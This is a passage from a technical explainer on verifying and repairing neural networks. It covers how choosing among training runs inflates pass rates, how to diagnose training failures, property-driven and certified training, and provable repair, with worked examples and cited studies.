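Choosing among runs is riskier if the check can miss failures. A network that fails on 0.1% of inputs passes 1,000 random tests with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. If ten such networks fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one passes is

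$$1 - (1 - 0.37)^{10} \approx 0.99$$

The engineers would almost certainly find a network that passes every test, even though none of the ten complies. Even if 30% of training runs produced a compliant network and the rest produced networks that failed on 0.1% of inputs, about 46% of the networks that passed would still be non-compliant.

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 networks, differing only in their seeds, to steer an agent around obstacles, and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for each. In another evaluation, the same networks had collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62%. If those rates are per trial, a network that collides in 0.33% of trials would pass 100 trials about 72% of the time. A larger selection would not have helped,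 because Corsi and colleagues found no network that was safe over the whole range of inputs.

A targeted search for counterexamples is stronger than random testing, but it can still miss failures. Amir and colleagues searched for collisions by following the network's gradient and found 1,421 violations, while the verifier found 2,126. Engineers who relied on the search would have accepted some networks that break the specification.

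Seed selection can also inflate a reported score. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* reports a certified robustness of 74% for one network in its main results, but the mean over ten seeds was 70.7%. The 74% was the best of the ten results and came from the seed that the researchers had used to tune the training settings.

Engineers who have only sampled tests can allow for the selection by testing each network more than the usual $3/p$ times, where $p$ is the permitted failure rate. If they plan to choose among $k$ networks, they can reduce the permitted chance of a false pass for each network from 5% to $5\%/k$:

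$$(1-p)^n \le \frac{0.05}{k} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \gtrsim \frac{\ln(k/0.05)}{p}$$

For ten networks and a limit of 0.1%, this means about 5,300 tests per network instead of 3,000. The guarantee holds even if the networks tend to fail on the same inputs. Engineers can instead choose a network first and then run the usual 3,000 tests on fresh inputs. But if it fails and they choose another, they are selecting again and need the stricter limit.

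## When a network fails, how can engineers tell whether training is to blame?

A failed check shows that a network breaks its specification, or that nobody has yet shown that it complies, but it does not identify the cause. Retraining helps with only some causes. The five below are common, and several can be present at once.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier erred or could not decide | Run the network on the reported counterexample, or try a second verifier | The counterexample is false, or the second verifier finds a proof |
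| No network can meet the specification | Look for requirements that contradict each other | Two properties demand incompatible outputs |
| The data omit or contradict the requirement | Compare the property with the training examples it covers | There are no such examples, or their labels break the property |
| The network is too small | Prove a lower limit on the error of any network of this size | The limit is above what the specification allows |
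| Training stopped too early or at a poor minimum | Build a network of the same size with a lower loss and check it | Such a network exists and complies |

It makes sense to work down the table, because the upper tests are usually cheaper.

### Ruling out the other causes

When two verifiers disagree about a property, running the network on the reported counterexample shows which one is wrong, as *DelBugV* (2023) points out.

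Undecided verdicts are harder to interpret. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built 225 problems in which the network complies by design, and gave verifiers ten minutes for each. α,β-CROWN proved 193 of them. On one group of 14, Marabou proved two and PyRAT proved all 14, so a second verifier is worth trying before retraining. Giving a verifier more time may not help. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that more than half of the inconclusive verdicts in its tests came close to the 900-second limit, but almost a third came within the first few seconds, because many verifiers reject some problems.

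*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* notes that, for the 45 collision-avoidance networks, every input has some output that satisfies all the relevant safety properties. A network can't meet its specification without this condition, but the condition is not always sufficient. For example, a specification might require an output of at most 0 for every $x < 0.5$ and at least 1 for every $x > 0.5$. These requirements don't conflict at any single input, but no ReLU network can satisfy both, because it is continuous and cannot jump from 0 to 1. *ConflictGuide* (2026) distinguishes incompatible requirements like these, which better training cannot fix, from compatible requirements that compete during training, for example because one produces much larger gradients.

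To test the data, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) calculates a contradiction rate for each rule $r$:

$$d_r = \frac{|V_r|}{|E_r|}$$

Here $E_r$ is the set of cases in the data to which the rule applies, and $V_r$ is the set of those that break it. If the rate is positive, some cases in the data break the rule. If $E_r$ is empty, the rate is undefined because the data contain no cases to which the rule applies. In collision avoidance, engineers can compare the network with its table. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) shows a trained network with unsafe regions that the table lacks, so the table did not cause them.

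Size is the hardest cause to separate from poor training. The obvious test is to train a larger network, but if it passes, the result is ambiguous. Extra units let a network represent more functions, but they also remove spurious minima, as Huang and colleagues found. A clear answer requires a lower limit on the loss. For linear networks, Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Training Under Challenge*, give the lowest possible squared error exactly:

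$$\|Y(I - P_X)\|^2 + \sum_{j>r} \sigma_j^2(YP_X)$$

The matrix $Y$ holds the desired outputs, and $YP_X$ is the part of them that a linear function of the inputs can reproduce. The first term is the error of the best linear function. The second is the extra error from having only $r$ units in the narrowest layer. The singular values $\sigma_j$ measure the strength of each independent pattern in the outputs. ReLU networks have no such general formula.

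### Why a flat training curve does not identify the cause

Yeganegi and colleagues use a model that simply multiplies its weights together. With ten weights, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_{10} - 1)^2$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives a loss of zero. If every weight starts at 0.1, the loss is almost exactly 0.5 and its slope with respect to each weight is about $10^{-9}$. With a step size of 1, gradient descent needs more than 12 million steps to double the weights. The training curve looks flat and the gradient is tiny, even though the model is large enough to reach zero loss and is not at a local minimum.

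Networks can also keep learning while the loss barely changes. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks to add numbers modulo 31. Over 7,500 steps, the training loss varied by less than 8% in every run, while accuracy on sums outside the training data rose from zero to above 90%. Their training method takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, so ordinary gradient descent may behave differently. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes small transformers whose loss stayed level for a long time and then suddenly fell to the optimum.

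A small gradient does not establish that training has reached a minimum, or even a point where the gradient is zero. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, found that the weights can still travel far through flat regions when the loss appears to have settled. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (2020) tested algorithms designed to find points of zero gradient. Most of the points these algorithms found had a small but nonzero gradient.

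Engineers can rule out one cause of a plateau, an excessive step size, by continuing training with shrinking steps. In an experiment in *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024), this only lowered the loss from about 0.082 to 0.0815, which indicated that the network was at a stationary point. However, label noise would give even the true function a loss of about 0.09, so a lower training loss would not necessarily have meant a better network.

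Some debugging tools monitor several symptoms together. The tool in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses stagnant loss, dead units and vanishing gradients to suggest a likely root cause. These suggestions are useful leads, but *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) warns that one symptom often has several possible causes.

### Building rivals to the trained network

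Yeganegi and colleagues propose a more direct test, which is to try to build a better network of the same kind. It has four steps:

1. The engineers fix the kind of network, the data, the loss and the numerical precision, and choose a reference network of that kind. They also declare in advance which challenges they will run, how much computation each may use, and how small an improvement they will ignore.
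2. Each challenge builds a rival. One challenge recalculates the last layer exactly and keeps all the other weights. Another retrains a single block. A third cuts the network into segments, retrains each from a new start to reproduce the original segment's output, and joins them together.
3. The engineers run each rival as a complete network and calculate the same loss on the same data. Segments that fit well separately may work badly together, so only this final loss counts.
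4. They compare the losses. The trained network is "red" if the reference beats it, "yellow" if it beats the reference but a rival beats it, and "green" if it passes every required challenge. If a required challenge does not finish, the result is inconclusive.

Let $J$ be the trained network's loss, $B$ a rival's loss and $J^*$ the lowest loss that any network of this kind can reach. The rival is one of those networks, so $J^* \le B$ and therefore

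$$J - J^* \ge J - B$$

If another set of weights gives the same network a loss 0.1 lower, training ended at least 0.1 above the optimum. Anyone can check this by running the network with those weights, however they were found.

The method developed from a colour-coded monitor in *Data-Aware Training Quality Monitoring and Certification for Reliable Deep Learning* (2024). *Trust, but Verify* (2026) extended that monitor to low-precision transformers.

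Yeganegi and colleagues tested it on networks that remove noise from images, using weights of different precision. At 32 and 8 bits, the challenges yielded almost no improvement. At 4, 2 and 1 bits, the best rivals known had losses lower by a median of 38.5%, 10.8% and 23.9%, respectively.

They then took five trained networks at each of the three low precisions and continued training each network in several ways from the same point. With 4-bit weights, all five passed after more ordinary training, which suggests that the original runs had stopped too early. With 2-bit weights, only one of five passed after ordinary training, even with about twice as many batches as the other methods used. All five passed when training alternated between the last layer and the rest of the network. With 1-bit weights, every network remained worse than the reference, which also had 1-bit weights, so low precision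 alone cannot explain the shortfall.

### What passing the challenges shows

A network that passes has withstood the declared challenges, but it may still be far from the optimum. Yeganegi and colleagues construct an example in which training makes progress indefinitely without ever reaching the optimum.

In one version, a network with two ReLU units has to output 1 for each of four inputs. The first unit is on for the first three inputs and off for the fourth, and the second unit is off for all four. Training adjusts the hidden weights, and the challenge recalculates the output weights exactly. Each time training reaches the rival's loss, the challenge finds a slightly better rival, and training reaches that one too. From a starting loss of 0.625, the successive targets can be 0.339, 0.261, 0.225 and so on forever, approaching 0.125, the loss from the fourth input alone. Other weights would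 give the same network zero loss, but neither training nor the challenge ever turns on the second unit.

Coverage is what would rule out such a blind spot. It means that the challenges can reduce every kind of error the network might have. To measure it for squared error, Yeganegi and colleagues list the errors on all outputs and examples as one vector $e$. They combine the challenges' guaranteed improvements in a matrix $Q$ and calculate

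$$\kappa = \frac{e^\top Q e}{\|e\|^2}, \qquad J - J^* \le J \le \frac{I}{\kappa}$$

where $I$ is the largest improvement that any challenge achieved and $\kappa$ is the share of the loss that the challenges are guaranteed to remove.

They tested this on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, which they trained to copy another network of the same kind, so the lowest possible loss was known to be zero. With 24 images and ten outputs per image, the error could point in 240 independent directions, and eight challenges covered all of them at each of five stages of training. After 20 passes through the data, the true gap was 6.475. The best challenge had lowered the loss by 1.784 and $\kappa$ was 0.158, which gives a bound of 11.3, or 1.74 times the true gap. Across the five stages, the bounds were 1.74 to 3.02 times the true gap. A more cautious bound that allows for the worst possible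 error direction was 480 to 6,449 times the true gap.

The study confirms that the bound $I/\kappa$ is valid, but engineers would not have learned anything new from it. The loss cannot be negative, so the gap can never exceed $J$, which engineers can measure directly and which is always at least as tight a bound as $I/\kappa$.

A second version of the theorem is more informative when the lowest loss is above zero. Yeganegi and colleagues tested it on the last layer of a digit classifier. Twelve specially designed challenges gave bounds with a median of 4.78 times the true gap, while the bounds from eight simpler challenges were about 21,000 times too large. But ordinary least squares already gives the exact optimum for that layer.

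Full coverage is also impossible for some networks. A small collision-avoidance network has about 13,000 weights and must reproduce about 13 million scores. Small changes to the weights can move those scores in at most 13,000 independent directions, so most directions remain uncovered.

In the image-denoising study, the challenges and repairs took 0.60 hours of accelerator time, compared with 0.54 hours for ordinary training. Yeganegi and colleagues suggest running challenges that need little computation throughout training and keeping those that need more for important decisions. Proving that training was poor takes much less computation than proving it was good, because finding a better rival requires no coverage calculation.

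### From a lower loss to the specification

A certificate about the loss does not directly show whether a network meets its specification. Yeganegi and colleagues accept this limitation and say that safety and robustness need separate evidence. In their denoising study, repairing the low-precision networks improved image quality in all nine runs, but image quality is an average, so a network could score well and still breach its specification.

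To test whether poor training explains the failure, engineers can run the verifier on the rival. If the rival complies, the network is large enough to satisfy the property, and poor training becomes a plausible explanation. If the rival has a much lower loss but breaks the same property, better training has not solved the problem, and engineers should re-examine the data or the choice of loss. Equally accurate networks can differ in compliance, so one compliant rival could be luck, and it is worth checking several.

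### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a small controller receives one of four signals at a time. It must output a value within 0.1 of 1 for the first three signals and within 0.1 of −1 for the fourth. It has two ReLU units:

$$f(x) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x) + b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v \cdot x)$$

After training, a verifier reports that the network fails on the fourth signal. The engineers run the network and get outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the counterexample is real. The four requirements concern different inputs, and the function $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_4$ meets them all. The training data contain all four signals with the right labels.

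The remaining explanations are size and training. Either could explain why the loss, half the mean squared error, is level at 0.125 with a gradient of exactly zero. More training changes nothing. Recalculating $a$ and $b$ does not help either, because both units are off for the fourth signal. If the engineers had declared only these two challenges, the network would have passed.

In a third challenge, restarting the second unit yields $v = (0, 0, 0, 1)$ with $b = -1$. This rival has zero loss and gives the right output for every signal. Training therefore ended with a loss exactly 0.125 above the optimum, and the engineers can blame it for the failure because a network of the same size complies with the specification.

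If the network had only one unit, the same symptoms would have a different cause. All its nonzero outputs would have the same sign, so its best possible outputs would be 1, 1, 1 and 0, again with a loss of 0.125. Better training could not lower that loss, so the engineers would have to add a unit.

If the fourth signal had been missing from the training data, the two-unit network with these outputs would have had zero loss and passed every possible challenge. Adding the missing example and continuing training would not make the network comply, because both units are off for that signal. The engineers would also have to restart the second unit.

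## Can the specification be built into training?

Engineers can build a property into training, but with most methods they still have to check the finished network. A penalty for violations steers training towards compliance but doesn't prove that the network complies. Training on a verifier's bounds or counterexamples can end with a proof, but it may not. Only a network designed to keep its outputs inside the permitted set has the property regardless of when training stops.

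### Turning a property into a penalty

Property-driven training methods train a network directly on its specification. The simplest kind translates the property into a number that is zero when the property holds and adds that number to the loss. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) gives rules for the translation. The requirement $a \le b$ becomes $\max(a-b,\,0)$, "and" becomes a sum, and "or" becomes a product.

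Take the collision-avoidance property that forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. The lowest score marks the best advisory, so at least one of the four turns must score no higher than "clear of conflict". (DL2 has a further term to rule out ties.) Joining the four comparisons by "or" gives

$$P(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{4} \max\big(y_k - y_{\mathrm{COC}},\, 0\big)$$

where $y_k$ is the score of turn $k$ and $y_{\mathrm{COC}}$ that of "clear of conflict". If "clear of conflict" scores 1 and the turns score 2, 2, 3 and 4, the penalty is $1 \times 1 \times 2 \times 3 = 6$. Lowering any one turn's score to 1 brings it to zero.

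The property covers a whole region $X_\varphi$, so training should reduce the penalty at the worst input there:

$$\min_w \;\; \lambda\, L(w) + (1-\lambda) \max_{x \in X_\varphi} P(x)$$

The number $\lambda$ balances fitting the data against satisfying the property. Finding the true maximum of the penalty over the region is as hard as verification, so training approximates it with a search. The search starts at an input in the region, moves in the direction that increases the penalty, and returns to the nearest permitted input whenever it leaves the region. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the penalty at the worst input found.

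*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a controller for a gliding drone. One property requires a moderate output when the drone is near its target path and at a suitable angle. After ordinary training, the search found a violation around every test point. After training with the DL2 penalty, it found none around 95% of them, but the controller's root-mean-square error rose from 3% to 9% of its output range.

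### What a low penalty proves

Any DL2 penalty above zero means that the network breaks the property at that input. If all four turns score 0.1 more than "clear of conflict", the penalty is only 0.0001, yet the network still gives the forbidden advisory. The penalty's slope with respect to each turn's score is 0.001, so training has nearly stopped correcting the error.

A penalty of zero shows compliance only at the inputs where someone calculated it. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, measured how much this matters by running both a search and a verifier on the same networks. Their clothing property says that no small change to a picture of clothing may give any type of footwear a higher score than the correct class, and vice versa. They also tested the robustness of digit classifiers. The figures are averages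 over five seeds, and the verifier had 30 seconds per image:

| Property | Penalty in training | Search found no violation | Proved | Undecided | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and footwear | None | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 79.2% |
| Clothing and footwear | DL2 | 99.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% | 32.4% |
| Clothing and footwear | QLL | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% | 0.8% |
| Digit robustness | None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
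| Digit robustness | Gödel | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Digit robustness | DL2 | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% | 63.2% |
| Digit robustness | QLL | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% | 24.0% |

The Gödel penalty comes from fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. Networks trained with it passed the search on 94.7% of images, but the verifier found a counterexample for almost every image it checked. This is probably because the search follows the slope of the penalty. Gödel and DL2 penalties are flat wherever the property holds, so a search that starts at a compliant input has no slope to follow, even if a violation is close by, and training is then given no violations to correct.

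QLL, the translation that Flinkow and colleagues propose, avoids the flat regions by letting the penalty fall below zero. It replaces the product for "or" with a smooth version of the minimum:

$$P(x) = -\frac{1}{p}\ln \sum_{k=1}^{4} e^{-p\,(y_k - y_{\mathrm{COC}})}$$

When all four turns score 0.1 too high, the slope for each is 0.25, 250 times the DL2 slope. However, with $p = 5$, the smoothing makes the penalty −0.18 in this case. A negative value is supposed to mean that the property holds, but "clear of conflict" still ranks first. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved any link between the penalty's value and compliance.

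The results also varied widely between seeds: the 46.0% for QLL on digits has a standard deviation of 23 points, although some of this variation may come from checks that timed out. Networks trained on verified bounds varied much less in the experiments described earlier, so engineers have little reason to expect the same consistency from penalties. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls translating a specification into a loss the weakest form of property-based training.

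### Training on verified bounds

A search can miss the worst input, so it gives a lower limit on the worst-case loss. The bounds that verifiers compute give an upper limit:

$$L_{\mathrm{search}} \;\le\; L_{\mathrm{worst}} \;\le\; L_{\mathrm{bound}}$$

Certified training lowers $L_{\mathrm{bound}}$. If the bound shows that every output over a region is permitted, the property holds throughout that region. This would prove the whole property for collision avoidance with a fixed region, but it would prove image robustness only for the images checked.

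Whether training reaches such a bound still depends on the optimiser, and loose bounds can push it the wrong way. Recall the small network that had to keep its output at or below 0.6, now with two adjustable positive weights:

$$f(x) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

With $a = b = 1$ this is the original network, which complies even though interval bounds give an upper limit of $a = 1$. Training on that limit would reduce $a$ to 0.6 and the output at $x = 0.5$ from 0.5 to 0.3, making the network less accurate in order to prove compliance it already had. A better solution is the network $0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x)$, which computes exactly the same function and has interval bounds of exactly 0 and 0.5. But adjusting $a$ and $b$ cannot produce this network, because the input to its ReLU has to decrease as $x$ increases.

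Early versions of this training were unstable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the original remedy, which was to enlarge the permitted change to the image gradually over hundreds of passes through the data. Over the same period, $\kappa$ in the loss

$$\kappa\, L + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\mathrm{bound}}$$

fell from 1 to 0, so training began with ordinary accuracy and ended with the bound alone.

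Tighter bounds would seem to be the obvious improvement, but they usually produce worse networks than plain intervals. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite the explanation that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. The leading methods instead mix the two limits:

$$\alpha\, L_{\mathrm{bound}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\mathrm{search}}$$

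The mixture usually gives better accuracy for a given level of robustness. But it is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network meets the specification, and engineers have to run a verifier after training.

Melis and colleagues improve the search half of the mixed loss. They first train a teacher network on the worst inputs a search can find. A second network of the same design then learns to give altered images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the originals. Only the other half of the loss uses interval bounds. This method raised the share of images proved robust by up to 5.4 percentage points over an alternative that copies the teacher's internal features.

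Some of the apparent progress in this field comes from better settings rather than better methods. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the methods automatically, with the same budget for each, and compared them over the whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and certified robustness. Most methods did better than their inventors had reported. The improvements of recent years looked smaller in this comparison, especially where the specification allows larger changes to the image, and no method was best in every case. A disappointing certified score can therefore result from badly chosen settings, a form of sub-optimal training, even when the method is sound.

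### Training on counterexamples

A verifier can also supply training data. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, use a loop with four steps:

1. Train a network on the data.
2. Run a verifier. If it proves the property, stop.
3. Otherwise, take each counterexample, keep its input, and change its output by the smallest amount that satisfies the property.
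4. Add the corrected examples, along with compliant variations of them, to the data and start again.

In their illustration, the output must be at most 0 whenever the input is at most 0, but the network outputs 10 for an input of −3. The smallest correction to the output is −10, so the loop adds a training example with input −3 and output 0.

If the loop stops, the verifier has proved the property for the final weights. But the loop may never stop, because there are infinitely many possible counterexamples and training may not fit the corrected examples exactly. Zavatteri and colleagues argue from general results in learning theory that it will stop with high probability, and leave the full analysis to future work. The learning theory results limit how often a trained network makes errors but don't rule out errors entirely.

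They tested the loop on small networks that rate how appropriate eight household actions are for a robot in a given situation. One property requires mopping to be the lowest-rated action whenever a child is within 0.6 metres. Three quarters of the examples to which the property applied broke it. The loop still succeeded for all 15 combinations of network design and step size, after 16 to 65 rounds, and the loss on test data barely changed. The property applied to only 2% of the examples, which helps to explain why compliance had so little effect on the average loss.

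Training settings mattered far more for a second property, which compares two situations. For a network with six layers of nine units, the largest step size produced a network proven to comply after nine rounds and six minutes, with a final loss of 0.066. The smallest step size took 136 rounds and over 14 hours, and the loss rose from 0.060 to 0.161. Both networks comply, but the second performs much worse. Each round began with new random weights, so chance may explain part of the difference.

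The master's thesis *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods* (Muraro, 2024–25) applied the loop to 40 networks for an open-source version of horizontal collision avoidance. Each round continued training the existing network for one pass through the data instead of starting afresh. After an average of 14 rounds, all 40 networks satisfied six properties at once. Their accuracy fell by an average of 1.29 percentage points, and by 8 points in the worst case. If that accuracy refers to the full table of 2.15 million states, the loop added an average of about 28,000 wrong advisories per network.

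A separate property requires a strong left turn for a nearby intruder even when the previous advisory was a weak right turn. The property disagrees with the table in places, and the eight networks it applies to needed 44 rounds on average. These networks cannot satisfy both the property and the table, so engineers have to decide before training which one is the specification.

### How a property changes the search for good weights

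When data and property disagree, even the global minimum of the combined loss can break the property. Suppose the label for some input is 1, the property requires an output $y$ of at most 0.8, and the penalty has weight $\mu$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(y-1)^2 + \mu \max(y - 0.8,\, 0)$$

For $\mu = 0.1$ the minimum is at $y = 0.9$, which breaches the specification. The weight must be at least 0.2 to prevent this, and engineers rarely know the necessary value in advance. If the weight is very large, the penalty can leave the data with little influence on training.

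The form of the penalty also affects how much accuracy is lost. In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues trained digit classifiers to keep their outputs steady under small changes to the image. The DL2 penalty reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 97.0%, while a fuzzy-logic penalty reduced it to 86.3%. Both raised the share of images for which a search found no violation from under 1% to about 92%.

Some researchers want the network to satisfy the property throughout training. Kheterpal and Jeannin, in *Towards a study of performance for safe neural network training*, worry that steps confined to safe weights may leave training trapped near its starting point. For example, a network might have a single weight $w$, which it outputs as a turn rate in degrees per second, with right turns positive. An intruder is straight ahead, so the property requires a turn of at least 1.5 in either direction. The reference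 output is −3, and training starts at $w = 3$. Ordinary gradient descent moves $w$ from 3 through zero to −3. Training confined to safe weights stops at 1.5, because every value between 1.5 and −1.5 breaks the property. The constraint creates a spurious local minimum at 1.5 that the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w+3)^2$ does not have.

Kheterpal and Jeannin suggest an "exploration budget", a fixed number of steps during which the network may break the property. If the network still breaks the property when the budget runs out, training returns to the last safe weights. They proposed in 2023 to test this on the collision-avoidance networks but reported no results, so how often real training gets trapped this way is still unknown.

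### Designs that cannot break the property

The most direct way to enforce a property is to restrict what the network can output. If the output must lie between limits $l(x)$ and $u(x)$, the last step can be

$$f(x) = l(x) + \big(u(x) - l(x)\big)\,\sigma\big(z(x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $z(x)$ is the unrestricted result of the earlier layers. Since $\sigma$ always lies between 0 and 1, the output respects the limits for every input and every setting of the weights, including the random ones before training. A collision-avoidance network could similarly leave "clear of conflict" out of the ranking whenever an intruder is straight ahead and closing.

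More elaborate output layers handle more complicated sets of permitted outputs. Flinkow and colleagues list several. The Disjunctive Refinement Layer allows a set made of separate pieces, such as "turn left or turn right", and the Probabilistic Algebraic Layer enforces certain nonlinear relations between outputs. All of these layers need the permitted set in an explicit form, which is easy to write for a limit on a dose or a turn rate, but much harder for a requirement on a whole flight path or on everything a camera might see.

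The optimiser still determines how good the permitted outputs are. For example, a network that is required to turn may still turn the wrong way. The restriction can also slow training, because the slope of $\sigma$ is only about 0.00005 at $z = 10$, so an output close to the wrong limit hardly moves. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2017 finding that hard constraints had no empirical advantage over penalties. This is a reason not to expect hard constraints to improve performance, but it does not affect the guarantee.

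### A drug-dosing controller

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, combine a design restriction with verification. Their network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. In their model of the body, a dose $D$ raises the concentration after time $t$ by

$$C(D,t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V(k_a - k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

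where $k_a$ and $k_e$ describe how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug, and $V$ is the volume through which it spreads. The rise peaks at $t = \ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a-k_e)$. If $K$ is the peak rise per unit of dose, the network $f$ has to satisfy

$$c + K f(c) \le C_{\mathrm{safe}} \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } C_{\mathrm{safe}}$$

where $c$ is the concentration when the dose is due. The network also receives the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and the property must hold over the whole permitted range of each.

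This property concerns a single dose, but it implies safety for any number of them. Suppose the concentration is below the limit when a dose is due. If the doses are far enough apart, the earlier ones have already peaked, so their contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most $K f(c)$, which keeps the total within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. Sirman and colleagues proved this step in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used the verifier Marabou to check the property of the network. The Rocq proof assumes that Marabou's result is correct, so an error in Marabou would undermine the whole proof.

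The training itself was ordinary. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and learned from 50 simulated patients by minimising squared error. Sirman and colleagues recommend including examples near the safety limit and mention property-driven training as an option, but they do not cover it. One requirement, that doses are never negative, holds by design because the output unit is a ReLU. The upper limit could hold by design as well, with a last step of

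$$f(c) = \frac{C_{\mathrm{safe}} - c}{K}\,\sigma(z)$$

That would make the check of the upper limit unnecessary, but it would not ensure that the network treats patients well. A network that always gives a dose of zero satisfies the safety property but leaves the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, so the proof covers only overdoses in the model, not whether the doses work.

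## What can be done with a network that does not comply?

Engineers can retrain the network, repair it with a targeted change, or build a surrounding system that stops its errors from taking effect. Retraining is the most familiar option, but it can introduce new failures. Some repair methods guarantee the correction, though mostly for small networks. A surrounding system can guarantee compliance however poorly the network was trained, if engineers have either a complete table of correct answers or a safe controller to fall back on.

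### Why retraining can introduce new failures

The obvious remedy is to add the failing inputs, with correct outputs, to the training data and retrain. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) points out that this can take days or weeks for a large network, and that the original data may be private or lost. Fine-tuning avoids both problems by continuing training on the failing inputs alone, but the loss then no longer includes the inputs the network already got right.

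The small network from the earlier sections shows what can go wrong:

$$f(x) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1, \qquad a = b = 1$$

Suppose the output must be at most 0.4 everywhere and at least 0.35 when $x$ is 0.8 or more. The network's output reaches 0.5, so it breaks the first requirement but meets the second. A verifier reports the counterexample $x = 0.5$, and the engineers fine-tune $a$ and $b$ on that input with a target of 0.4. The second unit outputs zero there, so only $a$ changes, falling to 0.8. The first requirement now holds everywhere, but the output at $x = 1$ has dropped from 0.5 to 0.3, which breaks the second requirement.

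In general, changing a weight to fix a failure affects every input for which the weight's unit is on, however far that input is from the failure. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, fine-tuned a digit classifier with 98.0% accuracy until it got 50 misclassified images right, which reduced its accuracy to 67.0%. Retraining on the original data plus the 50 images raised accuracy to 98.7%, but most of that gain came from the 50 images themselves, which were in the test set.

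If retraining fails, engineers still do not know whether better weights exist, because gradient descent can miss them and a different step size might have worked.

### Repair as a constrained problem

Provable repair looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ to the weights that makes the network comply:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_{w+\Delta}(x) \in Y_\varphi \ \text{ for every } x \in X_\varphi$$

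For the small network, this reduces to a few conditions. The function is one straight line from 0 to 0.5 and another from 0.5 to 1, and a straight line stays within fixed limits if its endpoints do. It is therefore enough to require

$$0.5a \le 0.4, \qquad 0.35 \le a - 0.5b \le 0.4, \qquad 0.8a - 0.3b \ge 0.35$$

which are the conditions at $x = 0.5$, $x = 1$ and $x = 0.8$. All are linear in $a$ and $b$, so this is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. The smallest total change gives $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.9$, and the repaired network meets both requirements.

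Weights in earlier layers are harder to repair, because changing one also moves the points at which units switch on and off. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by using two copies of the network. The first copy keeps its original weights and determines which units are on. The second computes the output, and the repair changes only one layer of this copy. The output then depends linearly on the changed weights, so a linear program finds the smallest repair or proves that no change to that layer will work. The method works with any common activation function for a finite list of inputs, but needs a piecewise linear one, such as the ReLU, for whole regions.

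The two copies double the number of weights, and the repaired function can jump where units switch. The method also has to list every linear piece of the network within the specified region. The available tool does this only for regions of one or two dimensions, but collision-avoidance properties cover regions of up to five dimensions.

### Patches that act only where the network fails

The smallest change to the weights may not be the one that changes the network's behaviour least. If the small network's output only had to stay at or below 0.4, the linear program would lower $a$ to 0.8 and leave $b$ alone, which changes the output at $x = 1$ by 0.2. Lowering both weights to 0.8 changes the weights more, but changes no output by more than 0.1.

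The difference can be drastic in larger networks. Fu and Li examined versions of a digit classifier that an earlier method had repaired by making the smallest change to the output layer that would alter its answers on a few chosen images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 96.8% to 87.5% when the repair covered one image, and to 6.7% when it covered 25.

Fu and Li's own method, REASSURE, leaves the weights alone and adds a patch. It first finds the linear piece of the network that contains the failing input. A linear program then computes a correction $p(x)$ that brings every output on that piece into the permitted range while keeping the largest correction as small as possible. A small support network $g(x)$ equals 1 on the piece and drops to 0 just outside it. The patch is

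$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(p(x) + K g(x) - K\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-p(x) + K g(x) - K\big)$$

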